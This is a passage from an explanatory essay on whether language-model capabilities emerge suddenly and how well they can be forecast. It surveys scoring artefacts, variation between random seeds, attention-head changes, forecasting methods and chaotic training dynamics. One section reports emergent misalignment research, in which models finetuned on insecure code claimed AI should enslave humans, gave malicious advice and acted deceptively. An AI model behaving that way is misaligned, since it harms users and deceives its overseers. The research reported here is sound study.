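One can accept the mathematics and still argue that the jump is real. Someone who asks for a bank transfer, a phone number or a working program usually needs every character right. A model that gets one digit in ten wrong is hardly more useful to them than one that gets four wrong, and under edit distance 10541 and 90540 are equally good attempts at 10540. For the user, the step from 0.6 to 60 per cent is the change that matters. Schaeffer and colleagues partly grant this when they write that the best metric depends on human preferences. But this argument is about usefulness, and it doesn't imply that anything sudden happened inside the model.

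A more damaging reply is that smooth scores can mislead too. On multiple-choice tasks, Schaeffer and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing grade with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the probability a model gives each option and the correct value (1 for the right option, 0 for the rest), so lower is better. LaMDA's jumps then disappeared. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, point out that two models that do no better than guessing can have very different Brier scores. With four options, a model that always gives option A 100 per cent scores 0 on the quarter of questions where A is correct and 2 on the others, an average of 1.5. A model that always gives each option 25 per cent scores 0.75. A model family that shifts gradually from the first pattern to the second will show a smooth improvement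 without having learned anything about the questions.

Du and colleagues suspect that something like this happened with LaMDA. They infer from the low scores that Schaeffer and colleagues divided them by the number of options. If so, only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing. Du and colleagues make a similar objection to Xia and colleagues, who found that models assign steadily higher probability to the correct options on almost all BIG-Bench tasks. The models were also assigning higher probability to the wrong options, and the two trends separated only late in training.

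Du and colleagues then trained more than 30 models from scratch, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 benchmarks. When they plotted scores against pretraining loss, models of different sizes fell on the same curve. A small model trained long enough to reach a given loss performed like a larger one that had reached that loss sooner. This would explain why the size at which a capability appears varies so much between model families.

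On eight benchmarks, scores rose steadily as loss fell. The other four were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and two sets of mathematical word problems, one in English and one in Chinese. On these, all models stayed at chance level until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. The threshold remained for MMLU and C-Eval when Du and colleagues measured the probability of the correct option, a continuous score. They reported no such check for the word problems, so exact-match scoring could still explain the threshold there.

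The curve bends more than it jumps, since scores climb gradually once the loss is below the threshold. The threshold of 2.2 is specific to the models tested, because loss depends on the training text and on how the developer divides it into tokens. Still, performance stays at chance while loss falls, even on a continuous score, which is not what one would expect from the mirage argument.

### The same model, trained again

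Nearly all of these curves use one training run per point. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small transformers at each model size, each with a different seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting weights. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes the models fell into two groups. Some had learned a method that worked on longer numbers, others had not, and few were in between.

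This can produce a jump without any threshold. Let q be the share of runs that succeed, s their average score and f the average score of the failures. Then

mean score = q × s + (1 − q) × f

Suppose successful runs score 90 per cent and failed runs score 0, and the probability of success, q, rises over five model sizes from 10 to 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent. The mean score then rises evenly, from 9 to 27, 45, 63 and 81 per cent. A laboratory that trains only one model per size cannot observe these means. It might get scores of 0, 0, 0, 90 and 90, and conclude that the capability needs the fourth size. With other seeds, it might have concluded that the second size was enough. In a related counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that performance across sizes followed an almost straight line with one seed and jumped dramatically with another, although the data and all other settings were the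 same.

When Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token of each answer, the two groups remained separate. So the mirage argument does not explain them. Neither does the idea that a capability becomes available at one particular size. There was a real minimum, since one-layer models never managed the longer sums, however wide they were. But some runs succeeded soon above that minimum, well before success became the usual outcome.

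Training a large language model hundreds of times would be too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues instead took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights, and continued training on a mixture of news and MMLU questions, 80 times for each mixture. With 10 per cent MMLU questions, the smaller model's runs split into one group scoring near 0 per cent and another scoring at or above 25 per cent, the level expected from guessing. All 80 runs of the larger model scored around or above that level. A score near 0 on a four-option test means that the model was not producing valid answers, so the groups differed mainly in answer format. The result is also limited because the models had done most of their learning before the experiment began.

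A cleaner test used small models trained from scratch to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?". The training questions fitted both the correct rule, which depends on sentence structure, and a superficial one based on word order. On new sentences that distinguish the rules, three-layer models mostly scored around 70 per cent, which means they followed neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100 per cent, but some scored 0 because they consistently followed the word-order rule. An average over seeds would hide this split, and so would a single run.

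### What changes inside the network

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (June 2026), Baherwani, Chen and colleagues looked for the moment when a training run succeeds. They used Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers saved 154 snapshots of each run. The experiments cover five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each size.

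In one task, the prompt contains a string and then the same string without its last token, which the model has to supply. All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned to do this, but some smaller models never did. The point in training at which models learned it varied widely between seeds but came earlier on average in larger models. The probability a model gave to the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one snapshot and the next. According to the mirage argument, this per-token probability should change smoothly.

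The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention heads. Before it, the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly over the text. Afterwards, one attended to the previous token and another to the token to be copied. To test whether this change caused the jump, Baherwani and colleagues took the snapshot from just before the jump and made individual heads use the attention patterns from the snapshot just after it. They ranked the heads by how much each substitution improved performance, then substituted the patterns for the top 16 together. The earlier model could then do most of what the later one could, although the rest of the model was unchanged. Three other tasks, including completing numbered lists, gave similar results.

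Artificial tasks suggest why such patterns are hard to find. In one, each output bit depended on a fixed subset of 16 input bits, and the model had to learn which ones. There are 16 possible subsets of one bit, 560 of three bits and 12,870 of eight, and subsets of about half the bits were the hardest to learn. The loss stayed level for long stretches and dropped suddenly whenever the model found another subset. With 32 input bits, the model almost always failed to learn the task within 10,000 steps. But when the researchers nudged the attention heads towards the right positions, 16-bit tasks that the model had failed to learn became easy, so the difficulty had been in finding those positions. Giving a model more heads also helped, perhaps because each one searches separately.

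This could explain the split between seeds. If a capability arrives at a random moment, the finished model has it only if that moment came before training stopped. Larger models learn the pattern sooner on average, so a larger share of them do so before training ends. This explanation also removes the apparent conflict with scaling laws, because thousands of small jumps at different moments can add up to a smooth fall in average loss. Michaud and colleagues had proposed this idea earlier, and Schaeffer and colleagues called it very interesting.

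Baherwani and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes from elementary tasks and from models far smaller than commercial ones. Each task also consisted of a single prompt. When they tried several prompts for the copying task, the timing of the jump varied with the prompt, so the average score on a benchmark of hundreds of questions should rise more gradually than the score on any one question. It is unknown whether an ability such as writing a working program also appears only after a few attention patterns form.

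### Sudden is not the same as unpredictable

Whether a capability appears suddenly depends on what is plotted. The probability of a correct answer can jump within a short stretch of a single training run, while the average score over many runs tends to rise gradually with model size. Exact-match scoring makes either curve steeper. Schaeffer and colleagues were right that a jump on a benchmark is poor evidence of a jump in the model, but the later experiments rule out the stronger claim that models never jump. It is unclear how much scoring and chance differences between random seeds each contributed to the jumps reported for the largest models, because nobody has trained those models often enough to separate the two.

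Whether a capability appears suddenly is a separate question from whether anyone could have predicted it. Gradual progress can still be hard to forecast. Wei and colleagues had a smooth curve of losses for their six tasks and could not tell from it at what scale the scores would take off. People can also forecast a sharp threshold once somebody knows where it is, as with melting ice. Suppose a capability appears at a loss of 2.2, the best model so far has reached 2.3, and the floor in the scaling law is 1.7. The reducible part of the loss must then fall from 0.6 to 0.5. With an exponent of 0.05, that takes (0.6/0.5)^20, or about 38, times the computation. However, researchers learn the threshold from a model that has already crossed it.

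Better scoring cannot remove the uncertainty that comes from variation between random seeds. If 70 per cent of training runs at a planned size would produce a model with a certain capability, the best forecast a developer can make before training a single model is a 70 per cent chance that it will have that capability.

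## How well new capabilities can be forecast

Developers can forecast a new model's average loss far better than they can forecast what it will be able to do. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares average loss to seasonal averages and specific capabilities to daily weather, because performance on a single task can vary much more than the average. In one of its examples, GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition jumped from 8 per cent at 13 billion parameters to 80 per cent at 175 billion. A Google model that wrote computer programs improved very little as its size grew about a hundredfold, but its share of correct programs rose from 6 to 13 per cent when its size then doubled.

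OpenAI had more success with GPT-4, its 2023 model. The company used much smaller models to forecast both GPT-4's final loss and its success rate on a set of coding problems. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) write in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that the capability forecast spanned a factor of 1,000 in training computation. They add that it depended on the smaller models already being able to do part of the task, which gave OpenAI a rising curve to extend. There is no such curve when every existing model scores at chance.

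### From a forecast loss to a task score

Even when the curve rises, converting loss to a score loses information. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces where this happens on multiple-choice tests. An evaluator usually takes the probability the model gives to each option's text, divides it by the total for all the options, and awards a point if the correct option has the largest share.

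Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 2 per cent and each of three wrong options 1 per cent, with the rest going to other text the model might have written. The right option has 2/5, or 40 per cent, of the probability given to the four options. This is the largest share, so the model gets the point. A larger model gives the right option 4 per cent, one wrong option 5 per cent and the other two 0.5 per cent each. The right option's probability has doubled, but its share is still 40 per cent, and the model loses the point because one wrong option now has a 50 per cent share.

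Schaeffer and colleagues measured this loss of information in five model families with up to 13 billion parameters. For each question, they calculated the rank correlation between models' scores and the computing power used to train them. A rank correlation is 1 if two quantities always rise together, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one always falls as the other rises. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for about 90 per cent of questions when the score was the probability of the right answer. That share fell to 40 per cent when they divided this probability by the total for all the listed options, and fell further when they gave a point only if the right answer was the most probable option. Other benchmarks gave similar results.

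Forecasting a multiple-choice score therefore requires forecasting the probabilities of the wrong answers as well. The Brier score, which Schaeffer's earlier work had used to make jumps disappear, did not solve this problem because it also depends on those probabilities. Coding problems have no listed wrong answers, which may be part of why OpenAI's forecast worked.

Scores on ordinary benchmarks often do not follow a usable trend. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from a study by Gadre and colleagues. They counted a task as predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 tasks (39 per cent) met this criterion. On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, scattered widely, showed no trend or improved suddenly.

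The trends also depended on details that a forecaster might consider minor. Researchers who compare models trained on different text need to measure loss on a common text. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two text collections, RedPajama and C4, using CoQA, a test of questions in conversation. The RedPajama models seemed to improve sooner when the researchers measured loss on C4 text, but the C4 models seemed to improve sooner when they measured it on computer code. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another that offered more answer choices.

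The figure of 39 per cent depends on which models are tested. In one study, BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend because the models covered too narrow a range of losses, and a trend became visible over a wider range. Some of the 28 irregular tasks might also look regular if someone tested larger models, but that doesn't help a forecaster who has only the small ones. Averages are again more predictable than single tasks, since Gadre and colleagues found clearer trends when they combined dozens of benchmarks.

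### What small experiments can tell

Many researchers had concluded that scaling laws break down in small models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that the laws seemed to break down because researchers tried too few combinations of settings such as the learning rate. They fitted a scaling law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and checked it on models with up to 268 million. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations per model size, no law was visible. With 64 it appeared but was imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models need this much searching because few settings suit them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of the combinations came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million.

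Small models make the search practical, because one run of a model with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs at 34 million or 65,536 runs at 4 million. Extrapolation is harder. The scaling laws held about one order of magnitude beyond the models used to fit them, but when Lourie and colleagues extended laws fitted to independent samples much further, the forecasts diverged. They diverged because small models' losses are so far above the floor, the lowest loss the scaling law allows, that they give little information about where it is.

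Two invented scaling laws show how this happens, with computation C in arbitrary units:

L = 1.7 + 2.0 × C^(−0.10)

L = 1.2 + 2.5 × C^(−0.076)

Between C = 1 and C = 100, the two formulas' losses differ by at most about 0.01, so ordinary noise could make it impossible to tell which formula is right. At C = 1,000,000, the first gives a loss of 2.20 and the second 2.07. If some capability appeared once the loss fell to 2.1, only a developer using the second formula would expect it at that scale.

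The same problem arose when Lourie and colleagues compared two transformer designs that differ in where they rescale the numbers passing through the network. The design that was worse at every tested size seemed likely to overtake the other eventually if the fit gave each design its own floor, but not if they shared one. The researchers chose the better design by comparing how the two behaved near the tested sizes, including how hard each was to tune, and they recommend this over pure extrapolation.

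Knowing a model's loss is enough for a developer who only wants to build a better model. Models trained on the same text tend to have equal capabilities when their loss is equal, so the better design is the one that reaches a given loss with less compute. The developer can identify that design without knowing which capabilities will come with that loss. But developers often change the training text, and then this relationship between loss and capabilities no longer holds.

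### Tasks that every current model fails

Snell and colleagues tried to forecast a capability before any available model showed it. Their method relies on finetuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of one task. They found that finetuned models begin to beat chance at a higher loss than models that only see a few examples in the prompt. The more examples the researchers used for finetuning, the weaker the model that could get off the ground. They describe each curve with

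score = A × max(T − L, 0) + B

where L is the model's pretraining loss, B its score before it gets anywhere and T the loss at which the score starts to rise. A sets how fast it rises after that. The procedure is then:

1. Finetune many snapshots of a small model on different amounts of task data.
2. Fit a formula for how T changes with the number of examples D. T = k × (log D)^α + c worked best.
3. Put the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt into the formula as D, and read off the loss at which an ordinary, prompted model should start to succeed.

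Snell and colleagues tested this on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models. They fitted the formula to snapshots of the 3-billion-parameter version, which had made almost no progress on four benchmarks, and compared the forecasts with the results of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. All four forecasts of T fell within 0.1 of the true loss. They then measured how early a forecast could succeed by leaving out the more advanced snapshots. Forecasts worked with 4.3 times less computation than the first successful model needed on MMLU, 3.9 times less on school mathematics problems, 2.3 times less on judging whether sentences are grammatical, and 1.9 times less on CommonsenseQA.

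This is progress on a problem that previously had no method, though an error of 0.1 in loss can be large in practice. In a second experiment, Snell and colleagues used Meta's LLaMA 2 models to forecast when that family would begin to solve the difficult programming problems in the APPS benchmark. The largest LLaMA 2, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16 per cent of them. They forecast that the ability would emerge at a loss about 0.15 lower, which corresponded to roughly 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. A difference in loss only slightly larger than the permitted error therefore corresponded to a more than fourfold increase in model size. Nobody could check this forecast because Meta never trained a model that large on the same data.

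The method also needs training examples, so somebody must already have named the capability and collected solutions. Using it on a dangerous capability means deliberately training a model to have that capability. Snell and colleagues suspect that finetuning will reveal less about agents, which must combine many capabilities in one task. They also don't know why the method works. Finetuning might speed up a change that was coming anyway, or it might only bring out something the model could already do.

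### The order and timing of capabilities during training

Within a single training run, a developer can also watch which capabilities have appeared and try to predict which will come next. This would be useful if different models learned capabilities in the same order. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) use the term "implicit curriculum hypothesis" for the idea that models do share an order, and that simple capabilities come before combinations of them.

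To test this, the researchers wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a word or naming a country's capital, and 38 composite tasks that chain simple ones together. One composite task is to turn "run" into "RUNNING", which requires changing the verb's form and capitalizing it. They used models from four families, with between 410 million and 13 billion parameters. They ran the tasks on about 20 snapshots of each model from its first trillion tokens of training, and recorded when accuracy on each task first passed 80 per cent.

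The models learned the tasks in a similar order, with a rank correlation that averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs of models and never fell below 0.64, even between families trained on different text. Copying came first, followed by simple changes to words, then tasks that need knowledge, such as translation, and finally harder reasoning and many of the composites. The evidence that composites come no earlier than their components was weaker. This held in 54 of 76 cases, but in 19 the composite came before one component and in 3 before both. The agreement between models also dropped substantially when Liu and colleagues measured each model against its own best score. They argue that this is a poor measure, because a weak model can reach most of its best score very early while still doing the task badly.

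Liu and colleagues also predicted the whole learning curve of a composite task from the curves of tasks that the model represents in a similar way internally. The squared correlation between predicted and actual curves averaged 0.68 to 0.84, depending on the model. This is closer to reconstructing a missing curve than to forecasting, because they took the internal representations only from prompts that the model answered correctly, and predicted each point in training from the other tasks' scores at that same point. Nobody could do this for a task that no model had yet mastered. The order in which models learn tasks is more useful to a forecaster, at least for simple tasks whose place in that order is already known.

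Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to forecast when one capability would appear in a particular training run. Howe chose induction, the ability to continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the text, because researchers already knew a warning sign for it. Before a model can do induction, one of its attention heads usually learns to attend to the previous token. Howe trained 30 small transformers on an artificial language, with identical settings but different seeds, and raised an alarm when a head's attention to the previous token passed a fixed level.

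Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400 of training, depending on the run. The alarm came a median of 975 steps earlier, or about 15 per cent of the training up to that point, and the rank correlation between the timing of the alarm and the arrival of induction was 0.977. An alarm based on training loss reached the same correlation but came only 50 steps ahead, so it detected the change as it was happening. This is a good reason to report the lead as well as the correlation. Howe calibrated the forecast on half the runs and tested it on the other half. All 15 test models acquired induction within a forecast window 300 steps wide, while arrivals across the runs spanned 1,750 steps.

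To check for false alarms, Howe trained models that could not acquire induction, some on text without repetition and some with only one layer. The alarm never sounded. Howe then fixed the rule and tested it on a wider model and on a different artificial language. Induction arrived within the predicted window in 10 of 10 runs with the wider model and 9 of 10 with the new language, again with no false alarms.

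Howe then built a language designed to make the rule fail. In this language the previous token helps to predict the next one even when nothing repeats, so attending to it helps a model whether or not the model will ever learn induction. The rule gave a false alarm in all 10 runs in which induction was impossible. A stricter rule, also fixed beforehand, required the model to be slightly better at predicting repeated text at the same moment. It gave no false alarms, and in the 10 runs where induction did appear, it gave a median warning of 1,900 steps.

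The fixed lead turned out to be a coincidence of the settings. Halving the learning rate stretched the gap between alarm and arrival 2.27 times, and halving the amount of text per step stretched it 2.35 times. Across 80 runs the alarm came at about 84 per cent of the time to arrival, which gives

arrival ≈ 1.19 × time of alarm

This version passed a further test at a new learning rate, in 5 of 5 runs, but it is less precise. Howe fixed the range for the test at 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm time, so after an alarm at step 5,000, the capability would be expected to arrive between steps 5,550 and 6,800.

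Howe's tests are unusually severe, but they cover only one capability, induction, which has a known warning sign, in two-layer models that Howe trained on a single graphics card. The warning sign also came before induction in three families of public models with up to about a billion parameters, but these families have too few comparable runs to test a forecast for an individual seed. A company training its largest model has the same problem, because it has one run and no version in which the capability is blocked. For most capabilities that worry people, nobody yet knows what warning sign to look for.

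### How people have done

People also forecast AI progress by judgement, usually by predicting a score on a named benchmark by a named date. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compares 18 months of such forecasts with what happened. He finds that the general public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and most of what they expected within six months took six to eighteen.

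Todd's forecasts were among the bolder ones on his panel, but two of them were still too low. In August 2025 he expected AI to solve 32 per cent of FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The score was 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. He also expected AI to score 23 per cent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026, and models reached 53 per cent a year early. He did better at forecasting the length of tasks that AI can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long they take a person. Most forecasters expected three hours by the end of 2026, which models reached in April, while Todd's forecast of six hours looked on track in October.

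The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. He had given this a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need new ideas.

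He gives two other reasons for his misses. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something between the old trend and the new one. He also failed to appreciate that, on this kind of curve, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as big a step as a rise from 10 to 20. A forecaster who thinks in percentage points will see the earlier rise as negligible and then be surprised by the later one.

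All these forecasts depended on whether progress would stay fast, so their errors are closer to one shared mistake than to many independent ones. The choice of forecasters matters a good deal, since others did not share this mistake. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median participant in another survey expected 40 per cent on FrontierMath at the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7. The survey's forecasts were almost exactly right for RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, but 20 percentage points too low for the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench and about 13 points too low for simple computer use. Most members of Todd's panel expected a lower FrontierMath score for the end of 2026 than Epoch's participants had expected for the end of 2025.

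AI systems may soon make such forecasts easier to produce. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that they now equal or beat the best humans on standard forecasting questions. Nobody knows how well they do on less standard questions, which often include whether a new capability will appear.

### A result that researchers did not expect

People who forecast benchmark scores know what to look for, but in 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues published a kind of result that hardly anyone had been looking for. It concerns a model's tendencies more than its capabilities, but it is one of the few surprises in AI for which researchers recorded their expectations before they knew the answer.

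Betley and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o and other models to write computer code with security holes without telling the user about them. When asked questions unrelated to code, the finetuned models sometimes asserted that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice or acted deceptively. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not arise when the training code was secure, or when the data presented the insecure code as educational. The effect also appeared in a model trained on number sequences with sinister associations, such as 666.

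Betley's team discovered emergent misalignment by accident, according to Betley's account, quoted in the blog post *On Emergent Misalignment*. The team had trained the models on insecure code for an earlier project on whether models can describe their own learned behaviour. They happened to ask the models to rate their own alignment with human values, got surprisingly low ratings, and decided to check whether the ratings were accurate.

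Before publishing, the team gave other researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the hostility to humans and the mention of Hitler, according to a summary by team member Owain Evans reproduced in Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025). The survey's design guards against hindsight bias, and several people did say after publication that they would have expected the result. The survey shows that experts rated the outcome as unlikely when they saw it written down. It did not test whether any of them would have thought of it unprompted, which is probably harder.

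Later experiments have made the effect only somewhat more predictable. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports no clear relationship between model size and susceptibility across eight open models and thirteen finetuning datasets. Developers therefore can't simply extend a trend from small models, although each combination had only one finetuning run, so chance may have hidden a weak trend. According to *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), the effect is also more brittle than earlier work implied. Misaligned models had appeared to recover almost at once after a few good examples, mostly because the answers in the training data differed in length. When the experimenters evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make models misaligned and realign them.

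Finetuning can produce misaligned answers even when the training data are harmless. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) describes finetuning on harmless but unusual preferences. After finetuning on aesthetic preferences, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9 per cent) counted as misaligned, and after finetuning on scatological preferences, 47 of 1,039 did (4.5 per cent). Another team had reported 4.0 per cent for openly misaligned code. If harmless data can have an effect of this size, a developer can't forecast the effect just by checking whether the data look malicious.

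*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) offers the most promising predictor so far. In its experiments, misalignment spread more widely when the model had originally learned the task well. Before finetuning, a developer could measure how well the model has learned the task. However, the experiments used artificial data and tasks, and researchers ran them already knowing that the effect existed and what to measure.

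The table compares these forecasts by what they try to predict.

| What is forecast | How well | Evidence and range |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | Well | GPT-4 from much smaller runs; about one order of magnitude in size for well-tuned small models |
| Scores on a task that smaller models partly manage | Well for some tasks, poorly for most | GPT-4's coding scores over a factor of 1,000 in computation; 18 of 46 tasks in the 2025 study by Lourie and colleagues |
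| When scores on a named task will leave chance level | Fairly well, at short range | 1.9 to 4.3 times the computation, on four benchmarks (Snell and colleagues) |
| The order in which simple capabilities appear | Fairly well | Mean rank correlation of 0.81 in models of up to 13 billion parameters (Liu and colleagues) |
| When one capability with a known warning sign will appear in a run | Well in small models, untested in large ones | Median lead of 975 steps over 30 seeds (Howe) |
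| Benchmark scores a year or more ahead, by human judgement | Unevenly, and usually too low | Close on FrontierMath for 2025 (Epoch AI), far too low for 2026 (Todd) |
| Broad changes in behaviour after narrow finetuning | Poorly | Researchers rated the real results highly surprising; no clear trend with model size |
| A capability that nobody has named | Not at all | Every method here needs a named task, score or warning sign |

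## What forecasts cannot cover

Better methods may close many of the gaps in forecasting, but some gaps could be permanent. A limit is practical if more computation, more testing or a cleverer method could remove it, and fundamental if nothing could. At least five limits may be fundamental. Some processes may have to run before anyone can know their outcome. Training is sensitive to tiny changes, and agents behave differently in groups. A forecast can also cover only a capability that someone has named, and people keep inventing new ways to bring out what a model can do.

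### Opacity and unpredictability

These limits are distinct from opacity. A system is opaque if a person cannot follow how it reaches its result and unpredictable if no one can know the result beforehand, and it can have either property without the other.

| | Forecasters can know the outcome beforehand | Someone has to run the system to find out |
|---|---|---|
| **People can follow the steps** | A network with one weight, which a formula takes to 3 | The cellular automaton called rule 110 |
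| **People cannot follow the steps** | The average loss of a large language model | Hostility to humans in a model finetuned on insecure code |

A cellular automaton is a set of cells that all change together by a fixed rule, as in the Game of Life. The simplest family has a single row of cells, each 0 or 1, and a cell's next value depends only on itself and its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, so there are 2^8, or 256, possible rules. This is rule 110:

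| Cell with its neighbours | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next value of the middle cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A child could apply rule 110 by hand and check every step. But the rule, like the Game of Life, can act as a universal computer, so there is no general shortcut for predicting where every starting row will lead.

Havlík writes that a person can trace a traditional program rule by rule, unlike a neural network, and that the program's execution is fully predictable. Rule 110 is a counterexample, because someone who traces each step knows only what has happened so far. Conversely, developers can forecast a language model's loss without following its weights. So even if developers fully understood how a finished model works, they could not predict from that alone what a model ten times larger would do.

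### Processes that have to be run

Rule 110 illustrates a property that the physicist Stephen Wolfram named computational irreducibility. Israeli and Goldenfeld explain in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* that a process is irreducible if there is no faster way to learn its state after a million steps than to compute all million steps. This is close to Bedau's idea of a state that people can derive only by simulation. Wolfram's *What’s Really Going On in Machine Learning?* connects the core phenomena of machine learning with irreducibility.

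If the training of large networks is irreducible, no method, however clever, could predict the exact final weights without running the training. Nobody has proved that it is irreducible. Even if it is, training stops after a finite number of steps, so developers can still get the weights by running it. They just can't know the exact weights in advance, and most of them don't need to.

Israeli and Goldenfeld tested whether approximate forecasts of irreducible systems are possible. They grouped the cells of an automaton into blocks, kept only a summary of each block, and looked for a rule that would predict later summaries from earlier ones alone. Such a rule exists only if blocks with the same summaries always lead to the same summaries later.

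Rule 146 shows how it can succeed. Under this rule a cell becomes 1 only if it and its neighbours read 111, 100 or 001, and the resulting pattern looks random. Long unbroken runs of 1s, however, behave very simply. At each step the two end cells of a run turn to 0 and the cells inside stay 1. No new run of three or more can form, because three 1s in a row can only come from five. A run that starts with L cells therefore has, until it disappears,

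length after n steps = L − 2n

A run of 101 cells will be 21 cells long after 40 steps, regardless of the other cells in the row. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided the row into blocks of three and marked a block as 1 only if all its cells were 1. The blocks then followed a much simpler rule exactly.

They found such summaries for 240 of the 256 rules. That number overstates the method's success, because many of the rules are simple to begin with, and a summary can behave in as complicated a way as the original. For rule 110, the only one they knew to be irreducible, the predictable summary carried almost no information. It recorded whether a block of five cells was 01010, and because the rule never produces that pattern, the forecast is always no after the first step. They found no summary for rule 30 and 15 others, and did not know whether more computing power would have helped. Useful forecasts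 of an irreducible system are therefore possible but not guaranteed.

### Sensitive training and stable averages

Chaotic systems raise a similar worry. Stein and Raidl give the example of the logistic map, a formula that biologists use for the size of a population from one generation to the next:

x(next) = 4x(1 − x)

After ten steps, a starting value of 0.51 leads to 0.530 and a starting value of 0.52 leads to 0.996. Anyone who knows the start to only one decimal place can say almost nothing about the tenth value. The long-run distribution of values, however, has an exact formula that holds for almost every starting point:

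share of values below x = (2/π) × arcsin(√x)

About 20 per cent of the values will be below 0.1, another 20 per cent will be above 0.9, and the average will be 0.5. *Prediction* (2010) makes the same point about the air in an office. Each molecule's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, but physicists can still make predictions because they ask for approximate answers about the air as a whole.

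This is the main reply to arguments that chaos makes AI unpredictable, and experiments on networks support it. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a 14-layer network to sort small photographs into ten classes. They then repeated the training identically except for one starting weight, which they changed by the smallest amount the computer could represent. Such a change might turn −0.0066514308 into −0.0066514313. After three passes through the training images, one model classified 41 per cent of the test images correctly and the other 31 per cent. By the end, they scored 90.0 and 90.1 per cent.

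Summers and Dinneen repeated this with 100 models, changing a randomly chosen weight each time. Pairs of finished models disagreed on 10.6 per cent of the test images, almost exactly as much as when all the random choices in training varied. The standard deviation of their accuracy was only 0.21 percentage points, so the tiny change had very little effect on how many images a model got wrong, but it did affect which ones. A small language model behaved similarly. Neither network was a transformer, so the result may not apply in detail to current language models.

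Stein and Raidl stress sensitivity to the method for drawing a network's starting weights more than to the weights' exact values. In one study they cite, two methods that differed only in their settings produced error rates up to 12 percentage points apart. In another, a network learned its task with one method but not with the other. Feedback among the weights makes such effects hard to work out on paper. The training data and their order also matter. Stein and Raidl describe an experiment in which an invisible change to one training image altered a model's predictions for 16 of 30 test images.

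These findings mostly describe practical limits. Developers choose the method for drawing weights and can compare several methods on smaller networks. The altered image comes from work on adversarial attacks, in which researchers look for the most damaging change, so it is poor evidence about ordinary variation in data.

Stable averages are less reassuring when training outcomes fall into separate groups, as they did in the addition experiments by Zhao and colleagues. A developer then needs the probability of each outcome. Small repeated runs can help estimate these probabilities, but they easily miss rare outcomes. If one seed in 50 produces some capability, the chance that ten runs all miss it is 0.98^10, or 82 per cent, and a developer would need 149 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

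At the largest scale nobody can afford that many, so the developer has to rely on a probability estimated from smaller models, and that estimate may be wrong.

### Agents in groups

Companies increasingly run AI agents in teams that share messages and build on each other's work. A forecast based on tests of single agents can be wrong about these teams, even if the tests were accurate.

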